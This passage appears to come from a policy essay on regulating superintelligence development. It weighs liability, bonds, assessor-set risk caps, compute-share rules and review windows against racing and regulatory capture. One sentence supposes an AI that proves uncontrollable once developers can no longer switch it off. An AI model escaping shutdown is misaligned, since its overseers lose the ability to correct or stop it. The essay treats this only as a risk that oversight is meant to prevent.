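A government could also act after approval, by withdrawing a dangerous product or making its developer pay for the damage. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a firm that can test a product before release and keeps learning about it afterwards. Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

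If the regulator will order a withdrawal once the evidence becomes bad enough, the firm tests before release when the product's prospects are close to that point, even if tests are expensive. Releasing a product that the regulator would withdraw straight away earns nothing. Liability makes the firm pay while a harmful product is on the market, which gives it a reason to withdraw the product voluntarily.

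Liability can also offset the pressure of a race. In the testing example, if liability raised the firm's loss from a flawed product from 100 to 400, the firm would test for seven months despite its rival, and the chance of a flaw would fall from 16% to 3%. But if the firm could lose only 150 before going bankrupt, it would stop after three months, with a 10% chance of a flaw, because any liability beyond what it could pay would have no effect.

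A bond reduces this problem. The developer deposits money before it receives approval and loses the deposit if the product causes harm, so it can't avoid paying by spending the money first. But the deposit can't exceed what the developer can raise, and a large bond would favour the richest companies. If a product killed everyone on Earth, nobody would be left to collect the bond, and no company could deposit enough to cover the loss, which would be about $8,000 trillion at $1 million per life.

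Henry and colleagues also find that liability can discourage useful research, because a firm may have to pay for all the harm its product does while receiving only part of the benefit. When the benefit to others is large enough, they recommend no liability and more lenient standards for approval and withdrawal. A developer promising cures for everyone could cite this result, but the result assumes that the product can be withdrawn before most of the harm occurs. They acknowledge that after a single adverse event "the harm is already done", so liability wouldn't lead the firm to withdraw.

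Mistakes can be hard to correct even when they don't cause a catastrophe. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (2024) examines activities, such as company mergers, whose effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. Developing superintelligence could be a much more extreme example, since its developers might learn that it was uncontrollable only after they had lost the ability to switch it off.

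Penalties also work poorly when developers disagree about the danger. Facing a penalty of 100, a developer that thinks a disaster has a 1% chance expects to lose 1, while one that thinks the chance is 20% expects to lose 20. The most optimistic developer is the least deterred, and it may also be the first to apply. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that taxes on harm fall short because developers' beliefs differ and the regulator can't observe them. It recommends that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require testing in a restricted setting, and then use the test results to approve or withdraw the system. For superintelligence, however, the restricted test would require building the system.

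### Capping risk instead of certifying safety

Certification gives developers a finish line to race towards. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a system without one. It was responding to an open letter in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The letter has more than 1,300 signatories, according to IFP.

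The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access to each company that its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk of catastrophe from the company's operations over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a cap, such as the 1% a month in the project's example. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because checking afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible.

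A company at the cap could develop stronger AI only by making its work safer. It might choose an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but easier to control, and its competitors would have the same reason to do so. The first company to reach a milestone would not win an exclusive right, but it could still gain customers, so some incentive to rush would remain.

The AI Futures Project thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist companies' pressure on assessors, and fears that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. Suppose five equally weighted assessors all put a company's risk at 1.2% a month. If the company persuaded one assessor to lower the estimate to 0.1%, the average would fall to 0.98%, below the cap. Using the middle estimate would prevent this, but would also ignore a single assessor who had found a real danger. Assigning assessors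 at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would make it harder for companies to choose sympathetic ones.

A government could also misuse the assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could easily prove that an estimate was biased. The project therefore suggests three simpler rules that officials could introduce sooner:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their most capable models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
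- **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

These rules would leave auditors less to interpret. It can be hard to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that benefited its rivals, much as publishing findings removes the contest in Gan's model. The project would first require about 5% and raise the requirement as the publication rules improved.

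The two minimum shares also work better together. In Gan's model, a safety requirement alone led racing labs to put more of their remaining computing power into capability. The 70% requirement would prevent most of that shift.

Under fixed shares, companies might still learn from the work their models did for customers, so the project would forbid them to train on that data. Fixed shares would also add most of their delay at lower levels of capability, but delay is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. The nine-month rule would slow development more at that later stage. The risk cap could respond to danger most precisely, but it would depend most on the assessors' judgement and independence.

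### Which rules work together?

The table compares each rule's likely effects. Most of these judgements are based on models or on other industries, because no government has tried the rules on superintelligence.

| Rule | Race to be first | Capture | Pressure to relax the standard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General lifting with shared costs | Weakens | May worsen, as developers lobby together | May worsen | Could free untested systems |
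| Payment for evidence | Weakens, if payment is close to cost | Weakens, if applicants don't choose the testers | Little effect | Public money |
| Shared prize with hidden progress | Weakens | Little effect | Little effect | Duplicated work |
| Joint review | Weakens within the window | Little effect | May worsen, as several applicants wait at once | Delays early applicants |
| Registered tests and reported failures | Weakens the reward for cutting corners | Weakens | Weakens, if outsiders can see the record | Less flexible testing |
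| Limit on retries | Weakens | May worsen | Little effect | Rejects some safe systems |
| Licence that grows with evidence | Weakens | Little effect | Weakens, if the formula is fixed | Needs a known error rate |
| Withdrawal, liability and bonds | Weakens, if the developer can pay | Little effect | May worsen, if officials count on correcting mistakes later | Fails after an irreversible disaster |
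| Cap on assessed risk | Weakens | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Needs skilled, independent assessors |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens, because breaches are easier to see | Slows safe work too |

The most serious conflict is between paying for evidence and making applicants risk their own money. In the betting example, if the government refunded $9 million of the $10 million test, an unsafe applicant would risk only $1 million for a 10% chance of a $100 million licence, and would gain $9 million on average. The certifier would have to cut the licence's value to $10 million to remove that profit. A compulsory charge for joint research has a similar problem, because developers have to pay it whether or not they apply for a licence. Governments could avoid the conflict by funding independent researchers and leaving applicants to pay for their own tests.

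Hiding progress from rivals also conflicts with publishing failures, although the certifier can keep a complete record and release it later. Lifting the ban for everyone once one developer has proved safety is hard to combine with withdrawing approval, because a regulator that found a flaw in the proof would have to stop every developer that had relied on it. Liability would also be unclear, since the company that caused the harm might not be the one that supplied the proof.

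Joint review and registered tests complement each other. The review window gives developers time to finish their tests, and the register stops them from using that time to collect several sets of results and submit only the best. Neither rule would stop a government from ordering the certifier to close the window early.
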